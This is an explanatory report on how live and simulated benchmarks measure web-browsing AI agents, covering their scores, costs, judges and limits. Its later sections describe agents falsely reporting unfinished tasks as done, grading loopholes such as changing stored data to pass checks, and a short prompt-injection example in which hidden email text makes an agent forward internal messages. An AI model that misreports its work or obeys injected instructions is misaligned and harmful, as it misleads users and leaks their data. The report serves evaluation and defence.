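Filling in the exporter's twelve forms takes about as many steps as an average OSWorld 2.0 task, but it is probably easier. XLANG Lab left out tasks that were long only because they repeated the same work or joined unrelated pieces. If the agent makes a mistake on the third carrier's form, it can still complete the fourth correctly, but a wrong employee number or a missed email spoils the whole expense claim.

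These tasks were also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or about $350 per fully completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task, or $196 per fully completed task. A clerk at $30 an hour would cost about $48 for a 1.6-hour task, although many of these tasks need a higher-paid worker. The agents' costs also exclude the time needed to check which tasks they completed.

### Comparing 20.6% with 72.6%

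In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* labels this a partial score, so the matching figure from June is Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Comparing the 72.6% with June's 20.6%, which is a full-completion score, would overstate the improvement.

The difference between 54.8% and 72.6% isn't purely progress either, because OpenAI used a later release of the test, from August, and only the tasks that work without internet access. The fairest comparisons are within OpenAI's table, where its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same tasks. Astra was about seven points ahead of Sol and two ahead of Opus 5, its closest rival. Astra was also faster than Sol, taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation instead of 75.

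OpenAI's table doesn't give Astra's full-completion score, but Steel.dev lists both scores for several other systems.

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0's researchers | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Sai | Simular AI | 73.0% | 28.3% |
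| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The three systems with partial scores between 66% and 73% fully completed 28% to 32% of the tasks, so Astra's full-completion score is probably much closer to a third than to three-quarters. The table also suggests that agents have made moderate progress since June. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company that supported the benchmark's development, tested Opus 5 with the same 500-step limit as the June study. Opus 5's lead of about eleven points over Opus 4.8 amounts to about twelve tasks, so luck may explain part of it. Fable 5.1's score is hard to compare with the others because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading.

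Sai, an agent from one of the benchmark's collaborators, cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per fully completed task. That is far below the June figures, but the company measured the cost itself.

Scores have risen again since September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for that model, released on 9 November, compared with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These are again partial scores on the offline tasks, but from a newer version of the test, OSWorld 2.1. Astra scored 72.6% on the earlier version, so about seven points of any rise between versions may come from changes to the test or the set-up. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by about ten points when both take the same version, and comparing its score with Astra's older one would exaggerate that lead.

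Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and promised better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's comparison includes only the older GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show which company now has the stronger agent.

Full completion is usually the more useful measure for the exporter. A form with the right addresses and dimensions but the wrong weight would pass most checkpoints and still produce a useless price. A partial score is more informative for the building firm, which would benefit from an agent that finds most of the new tenders, as long as the firm knows which portals the agent missed.

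### What the copies leave out

Simulated sites cover little of the web's variety. REAL has 11 and OSWorld 2.0 has 31, and many of them imitate popular services such as Gmail that probably appear often in models' training data. The building firm's sixty portals may include old council websites unlike any of the simulated sites. Even a perfect score on all 31 sites would not show how well an agent handles an old, badly labelled form.

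These tests also leave out barriers that real sites put up. Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs and logged the agent in before each task, and OSWorld 2.0's own sites don't block bots. An agent could therefore score 100% on these tests and still not get past the front page of a carrier that blocks bots, which is one reason scores on simulated sites may not carry over to live ones.

Repeatable tests need sites that stay the same between visits. REAL keeps every price, date and availability notice constant, although testers can add delays and error messages. OSWorld 2.0 sends new messages during 10 of its 108 tasks, but each run starts from the same state. Such tests therefore can't show whether an agent will still work after a carrier redesigns its form, or whether it will notice one new tender added to hundreds it saw the day before.

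The automatic checks also have loopholes. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the script checks only the places along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route. Agents might also earn credit by changing a site's stored data directly instead of using its pages. The researchers had people and coding agents search for such loopholes before release, which should make the scores more trustworthy, though some may remain.

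Training on copies similar to those in a test could raise agents' scores more than it improves their performance elsewhere. Xie and colleagues' small model did better on REAL after training on other copied sites, so practice on some copies helps with others. OSWorld 2.0's researchers have published its tasks, websites and records of agents' runs, so any developer can practise on them. Companies also build private practice material. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning workflows from a maker of contract software into tasks for training and testing OpenAI's models. None of this shows that a company trained on the benchmark tasks themselves, but outsiders can't rule it out. Testing agents on new copied sites that the testers keep private would better measure how they handle unfamiliar forms.

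## Tests on live websites

Live websites expose agents to conditions that test copies leave out, such as changing prices, slow servers, logins and pages nobody has tidied up for a test. They also make testing harder, because testers don't control the pages or the records behind them, and the right answer may change from week to week. Any booking or order an agent made would also be real. Researchers therefore rely on human reviewers, AI models that judge recordings of the runs, or requests captured before they leave the browser.

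### Finding information

WebVoyager was for a time the usual live test, and scores on it were high. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 87% for the model behind Operator. But WebVoyager covers only 15 popular sites. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrowserArena* that WebVoyager's creators left out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, and expected only 22.3% of the tasks to have answers that stay the same in the short term. Steel.dev, which collects published scores on its *WebVoyager* page, warns that results also depend on which tasks a company removes and who judges the runs.

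Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) questioned these high scores in *An Illusion of Progress*. They built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people grade the runs. Operator scored highest, at 61%. Apart from Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Ohio State University's OSU NLP Group, which maintains the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, sorts its tasks by the number of steps a person needs. Easy tasks take up to five steps, medium tasks six to ten, and hard tasks eleven or more. An older agent, Agent-E with GPT-4o, completed 49.4% of the easy tasks, 26.6% of the medium ones and 6.8% of the hard ones, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*. Most carriers' quote forms would probably count as hard.

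*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes Princeton University's own tests on the same tasks, which combined 12 models with two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. In October 2026 the best result on Princeton's public table, *Online Mind2Web*, was still 42.3%, for GPT-5 with SeeAct. Princeton has stopped adding new models, so this 2025 score doesn't measure current agents. Operator scored higher, at 61%, although GPT-5 is the newer model. Operator was a complete product with its own harness, so the two figures don't compare the models alone.

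The effect of the harness also depended on the model. GPT-5 scored 42.3% with SeeAct and 32.0% with Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.3% with SeeAct and 38.3% with Browser-Use. A company choosing between the two models by score would have picked GPT-5 if it tested them with SeeAct and Claude if it used Browser-Use.

WebRetriever (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark used in the contest that Han entered, covers far more sites, with 1,550 tasks on 800 sites. It includes the 30 busiest sites in each of eight sectors, such as finance, health care and public services, plus specialist sites. Industry experts, managers, data analysts and students wrote the tasks. Each run starts from a given page, and the agent is not allowed to use a search engine.

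The benchmark has three parts. In the first, the agent only has to reach the right page. The second adds written directions for the site. The third has 100 tasks that require the agent to find the page and return a single correct answer. The table shows how often six agents succeeded, as judged by people.

| Agent | Reach the page | Reach the page, with directions | Return the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
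| Gemini 2.5 Pro, computer use | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer use | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16% |
| Browser-Use | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 16.5% | 24.8% | 8% |
| Agent-E | 11.6% | 20.4% | 9% |
| SeeAct | 9.2% | 17.1% | 6% |

The first two parts have 1,000 tasks each but share only 550, so some of the gap between the first two columns could come from differences in the tasks. Dong and colleagues checked this by running the same tasks with and without directions. Directions added about eight points for both Gemini and Claude. A building firm could easily write a page of notes for each portal, explaining, for example, that new tenders appear under "Procurement" and that the date filter resets after every search.

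The researchers also split the third part to see where agents failed. Gemini reached the right page in 43 of the 100 tasks but gave the right answer in only 21. Claude reached it in 34 and answered correctly in 16. Both agents failed to give the right answer in about half of the tasks where they had found the page. On a tender portal, an agent might open the right notice and then report the publication date as the deadline, a mistake that a record of the pages it visited would not reveal.

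Newer models do better. Han records that by September 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the benchmark's leaderboard with 47% on the third part, ahead of Kimi K3 with 28%. Han's 57 points came from a hidden set of tasks, so they are not comparable with the 47%. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so 47% probably understates what its best agent could now do. Read tasks on specialist sites can still be difficult because the answer is often in a chart, a filtered table or a downloaded document.

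### Submitting something

Most live benchmarks avoid tasks that change data on a site, because a successful agent would order a real meal or apply for a real job. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) works around this problem. Its 153 tasks on 144 live platforms include buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

A person first completes each task and notes the final request, the message the browser sends when the user presses the last button. The researchers record the request's address pattern, its type and the fields it must contain. When an agent later attempts the task, software in the browser monitors all outgoing traffic. If a request matches the pattern, the software saves a copy and blocks the original, so the site never receives it. Everything before that point happens on the real site.

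One task in ClawBench is to search the job site Indeed for senior software engineer jobs in Toronto and apply for the top listing. ClawBench's software blocks only the request that would send the application. In a check on all 153 human runs, it blocked every final request and no ordinary page loads.

This method restricts which tasks the benchmark can include. The researchers dropped tasks that need a code sent to a phone, an identity check or a payment they could not safely stop, as well as tasks with irreversible actions before the last step. The method would work on a carrier's form that goes to a salesperson, but less well on one that calculates a price immediately, because blocking the request would also prevent the price from appearing.

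Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in the same harness, OpenClaw, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The last column of the table shows the average cost divided by the success rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | $22.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | $3.90 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | $2.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | $8.20 |
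| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | $9.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | $34.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | $29.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | $3.40 |

These scores are far below the same models' results on copied sites. According to Neurohive's *ClawBench*, a news report on the study, Sonnet 4.6 had scored 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 66.4% on a corrected version of WebArena. All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. At least one model solved each of the other 85, so picking the right model for each task in advance would give a 56% success rate, well above the best single model's.

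Failed runs usually took more tool calls, such as clicks and typing, than successful ones. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, while Gemini 3 Flash made 45 and 74. The researchers attribute many failures to repeated attempts at the same obstacle. The exporter's harness could therefore treat an unusually long run as a warning and pass the form to the clerk.

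One task was to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle. Qwen 3.5 switched from the weekly calendar to the monthly view because the weekly one would take too long, and finished in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 couldn't select times in the calendar, tried about a dozen scripts and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash sent an invalid command and repeated the mistake for 125 of its 163 turns, until it ran out of time. Limits on repeated actions, like those in Han's harness, would have stopped it much earlier.

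Many agents did most of the work but stopped before the last click. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Sonnet 4.6 put the right two products in the basket and opened the checkout, but its run ended while it was typing the street address. The researchers closely read 26 failed Sonnet runs. Seven ended before the final submission, eight met a bot check, five got stuck at a login or sign-up page, and in four the agent chose the wrong version of a product. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

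An agent that fills in a carrier's form and waits for the clerk to approve it would fail a ClawBench task, but the exporter may want the agent to wait. The benchmark measures whether agents can work without supervision, and some models may stop before the last click because their developers trained them to be careful with purchases and applications.

The 33.3% may nevertheless overstate how well the agents perform. Zhang and colleagues passed a run if it sent the right final request, or if it completed every earlier step and was then blocked at a permitted end point. Their software captured a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, but the eight scores add up to 215 passes, so at least 104 passes, almost half, had no captured submission. Some of those runs would have left a real user without a booking.

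A second version of the test measures separately how often an agent sent the final request and how often the request's contents were right. It covers 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. In May 2026, TIGER-Lab's public leaderboard, *ClawBench*, listed one agent for this version, built on a model called Owl Alpha. The agent sent the final request in 48.5% of tasks but got the contents right in only 18.5% of tasks, so 39 of its 63 submissions were wrong.

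ClawBench's scores are already old. In June 2026, NAIL Group, which built the benchmark, still gave 33.3% as the best result in its project description. The eight models tested are now well behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have made large gains on simulated tests. These newer models could score much higher on ClawBench's live write tasks, but their simulated results aren't enough to tell how much higher.

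### Reading compared with writing

Halluminate, a company that tests browser agents, released Web Bench in 2025 and measured read and write tasks separately. The best score was above 70% on read tasks but 46.6% on write tasks. The best overall score was 66.0%, for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An exporter who saw only the overall score might expect to get about two quotes out of three, but based on the write score, fewer than one in two would be a better guess.

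Write tasks are harder for agents because they often require an account, contain more steps, and use forms that may reject a postcode without a space or a telephone number without a country code. A mistake in a single field can ruin the whole submission, while an agent looking for information can often recover by trying another page.

The gap doesn't apply to every pair of tasks. Opus 4.8 failed more than half of WebRetriever's information tasks, while Qwen 3.5 completed a long form on the insurance comparison site Insurify, a task that some mid-range commercial models failed. It worked through about forty screens, reading each one before it acted. That form resembles a freight quote more than most benchmark tasks do, and the result suggests that a long form is manageable if each screen requires only a simple step. A short search on a data portal with a difficult chart may be harder.

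### Long work across several sites

The exporter's real task, collecting twelve prices and comparing them, is longer than filling in any single form. *Odysseys*, by Jang, Koh and colleagues, tests agents on 200 long tasks of this kind on the live web. When it was published in 2026, the best model completed 44.5% of them in full.

For an earlier version with 120 tasks, Jang and colleagues paid 248 people in the United States and Britain to label parts of their own browsing history as tasks. They kept 696 of the 2,380 labelled pieces, used GPT-5.4 to join related ones into longer tasks, and checked the results by hand. They also wrote 30 tasks themselves. In one task, the agent plans a trip to a wedding in Palm Springs by comparing flights to two airports, checking the drive, finding a rental car and writing an itinerary in an online document.

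Each task has about six requirements, which are used to measure how much of the work the agent finished. In the earlier version, Claude Opus 4.6 met 82.9% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 52.9% of tasks. The lower figure of 44.5% comes from the larger version, which has different tasks, so it isn't evidence that agents became worse.

Scores also depended on how many steps the harness allowed. Almost no model finished a task within 15 steps. Success rose quickly between 20 and 70 steps and levelled off after about 80. An agent limited to 30 steps would therefore score much lower than the same agent limited to 100, while a limit of 300 would probably raise its score little further.

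Jang and colleagues also measure efficiency, the share of requirements met per step. The best agents reach only 1.15%, but a perfect run of 87 steps would score the same. No agent can score above 2% on a task that needs at least 50 steps, so the measure is only useful for comparing agents on the same tasks.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tests much newer models on similar tasks. Its 77 tasks include comparing products, planning trips and collecting records, and more than one result can be right. In one task, the agent recommends up to three studio flats. A program recalculates the monthly cost of each, and an AI judge checks that the rent appears on the page the agent cites.

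A task passes if the result scores at least 85% overall and no part falls below the middle of a five-point scale. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 54.55% of the tasks, the highest rate, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with 49.35% each. The difference is four tasks out of 77, which could easily be due to chance. Across all 23 combinations of model, harness and settings, 32.30% of the runs passed.

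The agents ran as command-line programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which search, fetch pages and write files, so the 54.55% does not measure how well they click through forms. It is more relevant to the building firm, whose agent has to read many pages and produce a reliable list. On the 25 tasks that involved comparing options, the two leading agents passed 48%.

Huang and colleagues also measured how quickly correct results go out of date. They kept one set of results unchanged and judged it again against the live pages the agents had cited. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. Prices, review counts and availability had changed on the sites. The exporter's comparison table will also go out of date, so the agent should record when it saw each price.

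### What a live task costs

The measured cost of a task on a live website ranges from a few cents to several dollars. On Princeton's Online-Mind2Web table, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 for 300 tasks, or about 57 cents each. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost about $5.26 per task and scored slightly lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash with Browser-Use cost about three cents per task and completed 29% of the tasks. In October, Princeton warned that a counting error had doubled some of the costs, so these figures are upper limits.

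Han paid $170 to $230 for a run of 100 WebRetriever tasks, or roughly $2 each. Most of that went on resending the five latest screenshots at every step. Han estimates that a discount for repeated input, which the contest's service didn't offer, and a more direct way of sending actions would together cut costs by more than half. On EverydayBench, Codex passed 32.5% of tasks at $0.10 each with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 39.0% at about $0.87 each with GPT-6 Sol.

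Short tasks can be very cheap. nekuda's *Results Explorer* gives median costs of two to eleven cents for agents that worked from screenshots, in a test of 49 tasks on eight sites that the company ran itself. Those agents succeeded in most of their attempts, which suggests the tasks were much simpler than ClawBench's.

In ClawBench, the people who demonstrated the tasks took a median of 266 seconds, which is $2.20 of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. GLM-5 cost $2.60 for each task it completed and Sonnet 4.6 cost $22.50, so neither model was cheaper than a clerk on these tasks. Neither figure includes the time needed to find out which runs had failed. The comparison slightly favours the person, because the demonstrators had probably studied the tasks.

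An agent that isn't cheaper overall can still save the clerk time by running overnight or working on several forms at once. Its success rate matters more than its price, because a clerk who has to check all twelve results and redo eight of them gains very little.

### How to read the scores

The table gives the best score listed for each benchmark, with its date. The benchmarks test different kinds of work and the scores come from different generations of models, so the scores can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty.

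| Benchmark | Kind of work | Best listed score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, Princeton's table | Short tasks, mostly finding information | 42.3%, GPT-5 | October 2026, with no models newer than August 2025 |
| WebRetriever, third part | Finding one exact answer | 47%, Claude Opus 4.8 | September 2026 |
| Web Bench | Write tasks only | 46.6% | 2025 |
| ClawBench, first version | Submitting forms and orders | 33.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 |
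| Odysseys, 200 tasks | Long work on several sites | 44.5% | At publication, 2026 |
| EverydayBench | Research and finished documents | 54.55%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | November 2026 |

Several benchmarks run every model in the same harness so that only the model differs. This makes the comparison fairer, but the harness may suit some models badly. In ClawBench, which used the OpenClaw harness, GPT-5.4 made a median of only four tool calls per task, and in 85 of 153 runs it simply ended the session. The same model completed 73.4% of tasks as a browser agent on the three business platforms that Bechard and colleagues tested. Those sites were easier, but four tool calls are too few to test how well a model operates a website. GPT-5.4's 6.5% score on ClawBench therefore mainly reflects how it behaved in OpenClaw.

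EverydayBench shows how much one model's results can vary with the harness that runs it. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of tasks in Codex, 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% in Qwen Code. Codex used a higher reasoning-effort setting than the other three, which all used the same one, so the harness may not account for all of its lead. An exporter who buys an agent gets a model and a harness together, and should look for results from that combination.

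#### AI judges

Human grading is slow and expensive. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers it for all 300 Online-Mind2Web runs at $3,500, or nearly $12 each, which is more than most of the runs cost. Researchers therefore often use an AI judge, and usually report how often it agrees with human graders.

Online-Mind2Web's judge agrees with human reviewers 85.7% of the time, according to the OSU NLP Group, and its overall success rates differ from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Careerflow, which sells an alternative to the judge, puts the error at 6% to 10%. The group tells testers not to show the judge the agent's final answer or other comments, because these may lead it to pass runs that failed.

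Dong and colleagues improved on this by giving their judge, NavEval, the requests that the browser sent as well as the last screenshot. A request can show that the agent set a date filter even if the filter is no longer visible. NavEval agreed with people 91.2% of the time, against 81.0% for the next best method. But it still scored all six agents one to five points higher than people did in both of the parts it graded.

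A judge's rate of agreement with people can be high simply because most runs fail. People passed only 9.2% of SeeAct's runs in the first part of WebRetriever, so a judge that marked every run a failure would have agreed with them 90.8% of the time. The share of successful runs that a judge identifies correctly is a better measure.

ClawBench's judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and the reviewer passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common. For Sonnet 4.6, they agreed on 47 passes, which makes the judge's 33.3% pass rate for that model much more trustworthy than its 6.5% for GPT-5.4.

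People also disagree when a task has no single right result. Anupam and colleagues let users submit 109 tasks and choose the better of two agents' attempts. When new reviewers looked at 25 of these comparisons, their majority matched the original choice in 63.2% of cases. GPT-4o matched it in 68% and o4-mini in 58%. With ties removed, the human majority matched the original choice every time, so most of the disagreement was about whether one attempt was clearly better. The exporter's task is much easier to check because a price is either right or wrong.

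AI judges seem to be more reliable when they check each requirement separately. On Odysseys, a judge that graded each run as a whole agreed with people 74% of the time. Agreement rose to 86% when it checked the requirements one by one and passed only runs that met them all. The exporter could likewise check the weight, both postcodes, the currency and the surcharge separately instead of asking a model whether the quote looks right.

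#### Answers that go out of date

The reference answers in a live benchmark must also stay correct. Han found that 13 of WebRetriever's 100 public reference answers no longer matched the live sites or used a different definition, such as the effect of a greenhouse gas over 100 years instead of 20. An agent that answered all 100 questions correctly from the live pages would have scored no more than 87. Han suggests saving a dated screenshot with every reference answer so that testers can tell a wrong answer from a newer one.

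Dong and colleagues plan to replace tasks that stop working with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from September and the following March would come from slightly different tests. Huang and colleagues avoid fixed answers by checking each claim against the current page. Agents' scores fall if the judging is late, so they judge all agents at nearly the same time.

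#### What an average hides

These benchmarks cover many sites but test each one very little. Online-Mind2Web and WebRetriever have about two tasks per site, and ClawBench has about one. This is a sensible way to find out how agents do on the web in general, but it gives almost no information about a particular site, because an agent that succeeds in only 30% of attempts can still pass a single trial.

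WebRetriever draws heavily on the busiest sites in each sector, and Online-Mind2Web uses popular ones, so their averages can't show how well agents handle less-visited pages such as a regional haulier's quote form or a small council's tender page. These may be easier than a busy shopping site because they are simpler and have fewer pop-ups, or harder because they are older and badly labelled.

Results by type of site are more relevant but are based on few tasks. In ClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 completed 62% of 16 shopping tasks, 15% of 13 travel tasks and none of the eight job applications. The difference between shopping and job applications is too large to be luck. With two successes in 13 travel tasks, the true success rate for travel could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than 40%.

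Testing an agent on the actual sites would help the exporter more than any of these scores. If the agent succeeds in all ten trials on a carrier's form, and the trials are independent, its true success rate is very probably above 74%, since an agent with a lower rate would do that less than 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Thirty successes in a row would raise the limit to about 90%. Trials on the same afternoon are not fully independent, so spreading them over several weeks is better and would also catch some changes to the form.

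At $1 per run, ten trials on each of twelve carriers would cost $120. For forms that go to a salesperson, the exporter's developer could copy ClawBench's method and block the final request during the trials, so that no carrier receives a test request. The clerk could then check the weight, addresses and dimensions in the blocked request against the order.

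## What agents report, and pages that mislead them

A clerk who can see the blocked request has what they need to check it, but in ordinary use the clerk often has only the agent's report. If the agent reports that a carrier's form wouldn't load, the clerk fetches that price by hand and loses a few minutes. In a silent failure, the agent does the task wrongly or not at all but reports it as done. It may copy a price from the row for a lighter pallet, or search a tender portal with last week's region filter still on. The result looks like a good answer, so nobody goes back to the site to check.

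Silent errors add up across sites. If each of the exporter's twelve prices has a 5% chance of being silently wrong, and the errors are independent, 46% of comparisons contain at least one wrong price. Because the exporter picks the lowest price, an error that makes a price too low also makes the exporter more likely to choose it. For the building firm, if the filter hides a tender, nothing in the list shows that it is missing.

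### Declared finished and actually finished

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap with six mock websites, including a grocery shop, a hotel search and a railway ticket office. Each site logs meaningful events, such as a change of date or an item going into the basket, along with their details. Each of the 152 tasks lists the events that must appear in the log. For example, buying an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg requires seven events. An agent that buys the wrong class of ticket satisfies six of them and scores zero.

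The researchers recorded two rates. Verified success is the share of tasks whose log contains every required event. Completion is the share for which the harness signalled that it had finished. They also counted the tasks that met both conditions. The two kinds of wrong report in the last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

| Model and harness | Completion | Verified success | Declared finished but not done | Done but not declared finished |
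|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 62 tasks | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Ouroboros | 86.8% | 79.6% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 1 | 18 |
| Fara-1.5 27B, screenshots only | 62.5% | 62.5% | 11 | 11 |

GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenManus had the largest gap between signalled completion and verified success, at 41 points. The harness signalled completion on every task, so the signal did not distinguish successes from failures. The same model made far fewer false declarations of completion in the other two harnesses.

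The gap can be positive or negative because it is a difference between two errors:

completion − verified success = share declared but not done − share done but not declared

In OpenManus, Luna declared every task finished, so its declarations could only outnumber its successes. Gemini in OpenHands declared fewer completions than it achieved, because 18 of its 87 successful runs ended without a declaration and only one run declared success falsely. Emelyanov and colleagues count a run that ends in a harness error as not completed, but they didn't publish how many runs ended that way, so the cause of the missing declarations is uncertain. Gemini averaged 132 steps per task in OpenHands and 8 in OpenManus, and some OpenHands runs may have finished the task and continued until something stopped them.

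A gap of zero can be misleading too. Fara-1.5 27B, a small model that works from screenshots, declared as many tasks finished as it completed, but the two sets of tasks differed, and 22 of its 152 reports were wrong. Undeclared successes also cause problems for the exporter. If the clerk repeats a quote request that had already gone through, the salesperson receives it twice.

These figures come from one run per combination, mostly with cheap or small models, on Russian-language mock sites without bot checks. Completion also records only the finishing signal, not the message that came with it. An agent that finished by explaining that it couldn't find the right train would still count as complete, so 41 points may overstate how often a user would be misled. The test covers actions more than answers, so it gives little evidence about errors such as reading a price from the wrong row. WebRetriever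 is more relevant to those errors, since its two best agents answered wrongly in about half of the cases where they had found the right page.

### The agent that logged itself out

In a much smaller experiment from 2026, a developer asked an agent to log in to a practice website. The developer had decided beforehand to count a login as successful if the page showed a "Logout" link at the end. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the agent failed in 34 of 89 runs and reported success in all 34.

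In every failed run, the agent typed the username and password, pressed the button and correctly noted that the Logout link proved it was logged in. It then clicked that link and logged itself out. In the final report of one run, it cited the Login link on the new page as proof of success.

The developer then ran two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times on each of four tasks. Both passed the login task every time, but they failed silently in 91 of the 120 runs on the other three tasks, which included counting elements and deleting them until one was left. No agent reported that it had failed in any of the 160 runs, and five runs reached the step limit without any report.

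Agents did report failure when it was obvious. In a separate test, the developer ended the session halfway through the login, which brought back the login page. Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. An agent may therefore report that a carrier's site logged it out, but fail to report that a date filter quietly reset.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The obvious and subtle failures happened on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how visible the failure was. One person designed, ran and checked everything. The agent read the page's text rather than its pixels, and all three models are weaker than those in current commercial products. Llama's failure rate ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions, although the developer had made no relevant changes. The company that hosted the model has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat the main test on the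 same service.

When the developer added three harmless links above the Logout link, the failure disappeared in all 26 runs. The agent probably still didn't know when to stop, but the link it would have clicked was no longer destructive. A carrier's redesign could hide a fault in the same way, and the next redesign could expose it again.

An agent also can't report something it can't see. Anupam and colleagues gave several models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which showed a privacy banner. DeepSeek-R1, which received only text, never noticed the banner, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. Some of those reports may have been right, because an agent that reads a page's code can sometimes get past a banner without closing it.

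Newer models seem to be more honest about unfinished work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the model as less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim to have completed a task. But it also describes the model as less honest under pressure, because the model more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false when the harm seems low. These findings come from Anthropic's general tests, so they don't show how often the model misreports work on a website.

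### Pages that steer the agent

Some pages mislead visitors on purpose. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a bright "Accept all" button with the refusal hidden behind several clicks. A 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer-protection networks found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined.

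*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on TrickyArena, a set of four websites with 14 dark patterns that the researchers can switch on and off. In one task, the agent has to buy the best-reviewed water bottle while the shop quietly adds a warranty to the basket. A program checks whether the agent bought the right bottle and, separately, whether it paid for the warranty.

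When a site had a single dark pattern, six agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The most capable agents were the most vulnerable. Skyvern and Browser-Use, two of the three best at the tasks, fell for 72% and 69% of the patterns, while Agent-E fell for 12%. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which the weaker agents failed the task but avoided the trap, and in most of them the agent got stuck or gave up before the trap could work. The stronger agents were better at getting past obstacles such as pop-ups, and the researchers suggest that they prioritized finishing the task, even if that meant falling for the trap.

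Another study, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), found that dark patterns steered agents to the designer's intended outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced.

A newer experiment shows that ordinary page design can have a similar effect. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required them to grant a permission. Each page offered a narrow permission that was enough for the task, a broad one that gave away more than necessary, and a refusal. They varied only which option the page highlighted or selected in advance.

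OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna completed every task on three kinds of page, but it often accepted the default permission. It chose the narrow permission, which was the correct one, 88% of the time on neutral pages, 40% when the page highlighted and preselected the broad permission, and 100% when the page preselected the narrow one. A test that measured only task completion would not have shown these differences.

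A carrier's form may preselect cargo insurance, express delivery or consent to marketing calls. If the agent leaves insurance selected on three of the twelve forms, the exporter will compare insured prices with uninsured ones, even if the agent reads every price correctly. The exporter can avoid some of this by stating a choice for each option in the instruction, for example "no insurance, standard delivery".

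### Instructions hidden in pages

In a prompt injection, someone places text in a page, email or document so that an agent reading it treats it as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing hidden text that asks for the last month of internal messages. If the attack works, an agent asked only to summarise the inbox also forwards those messages. The same text works on any vulnerable agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

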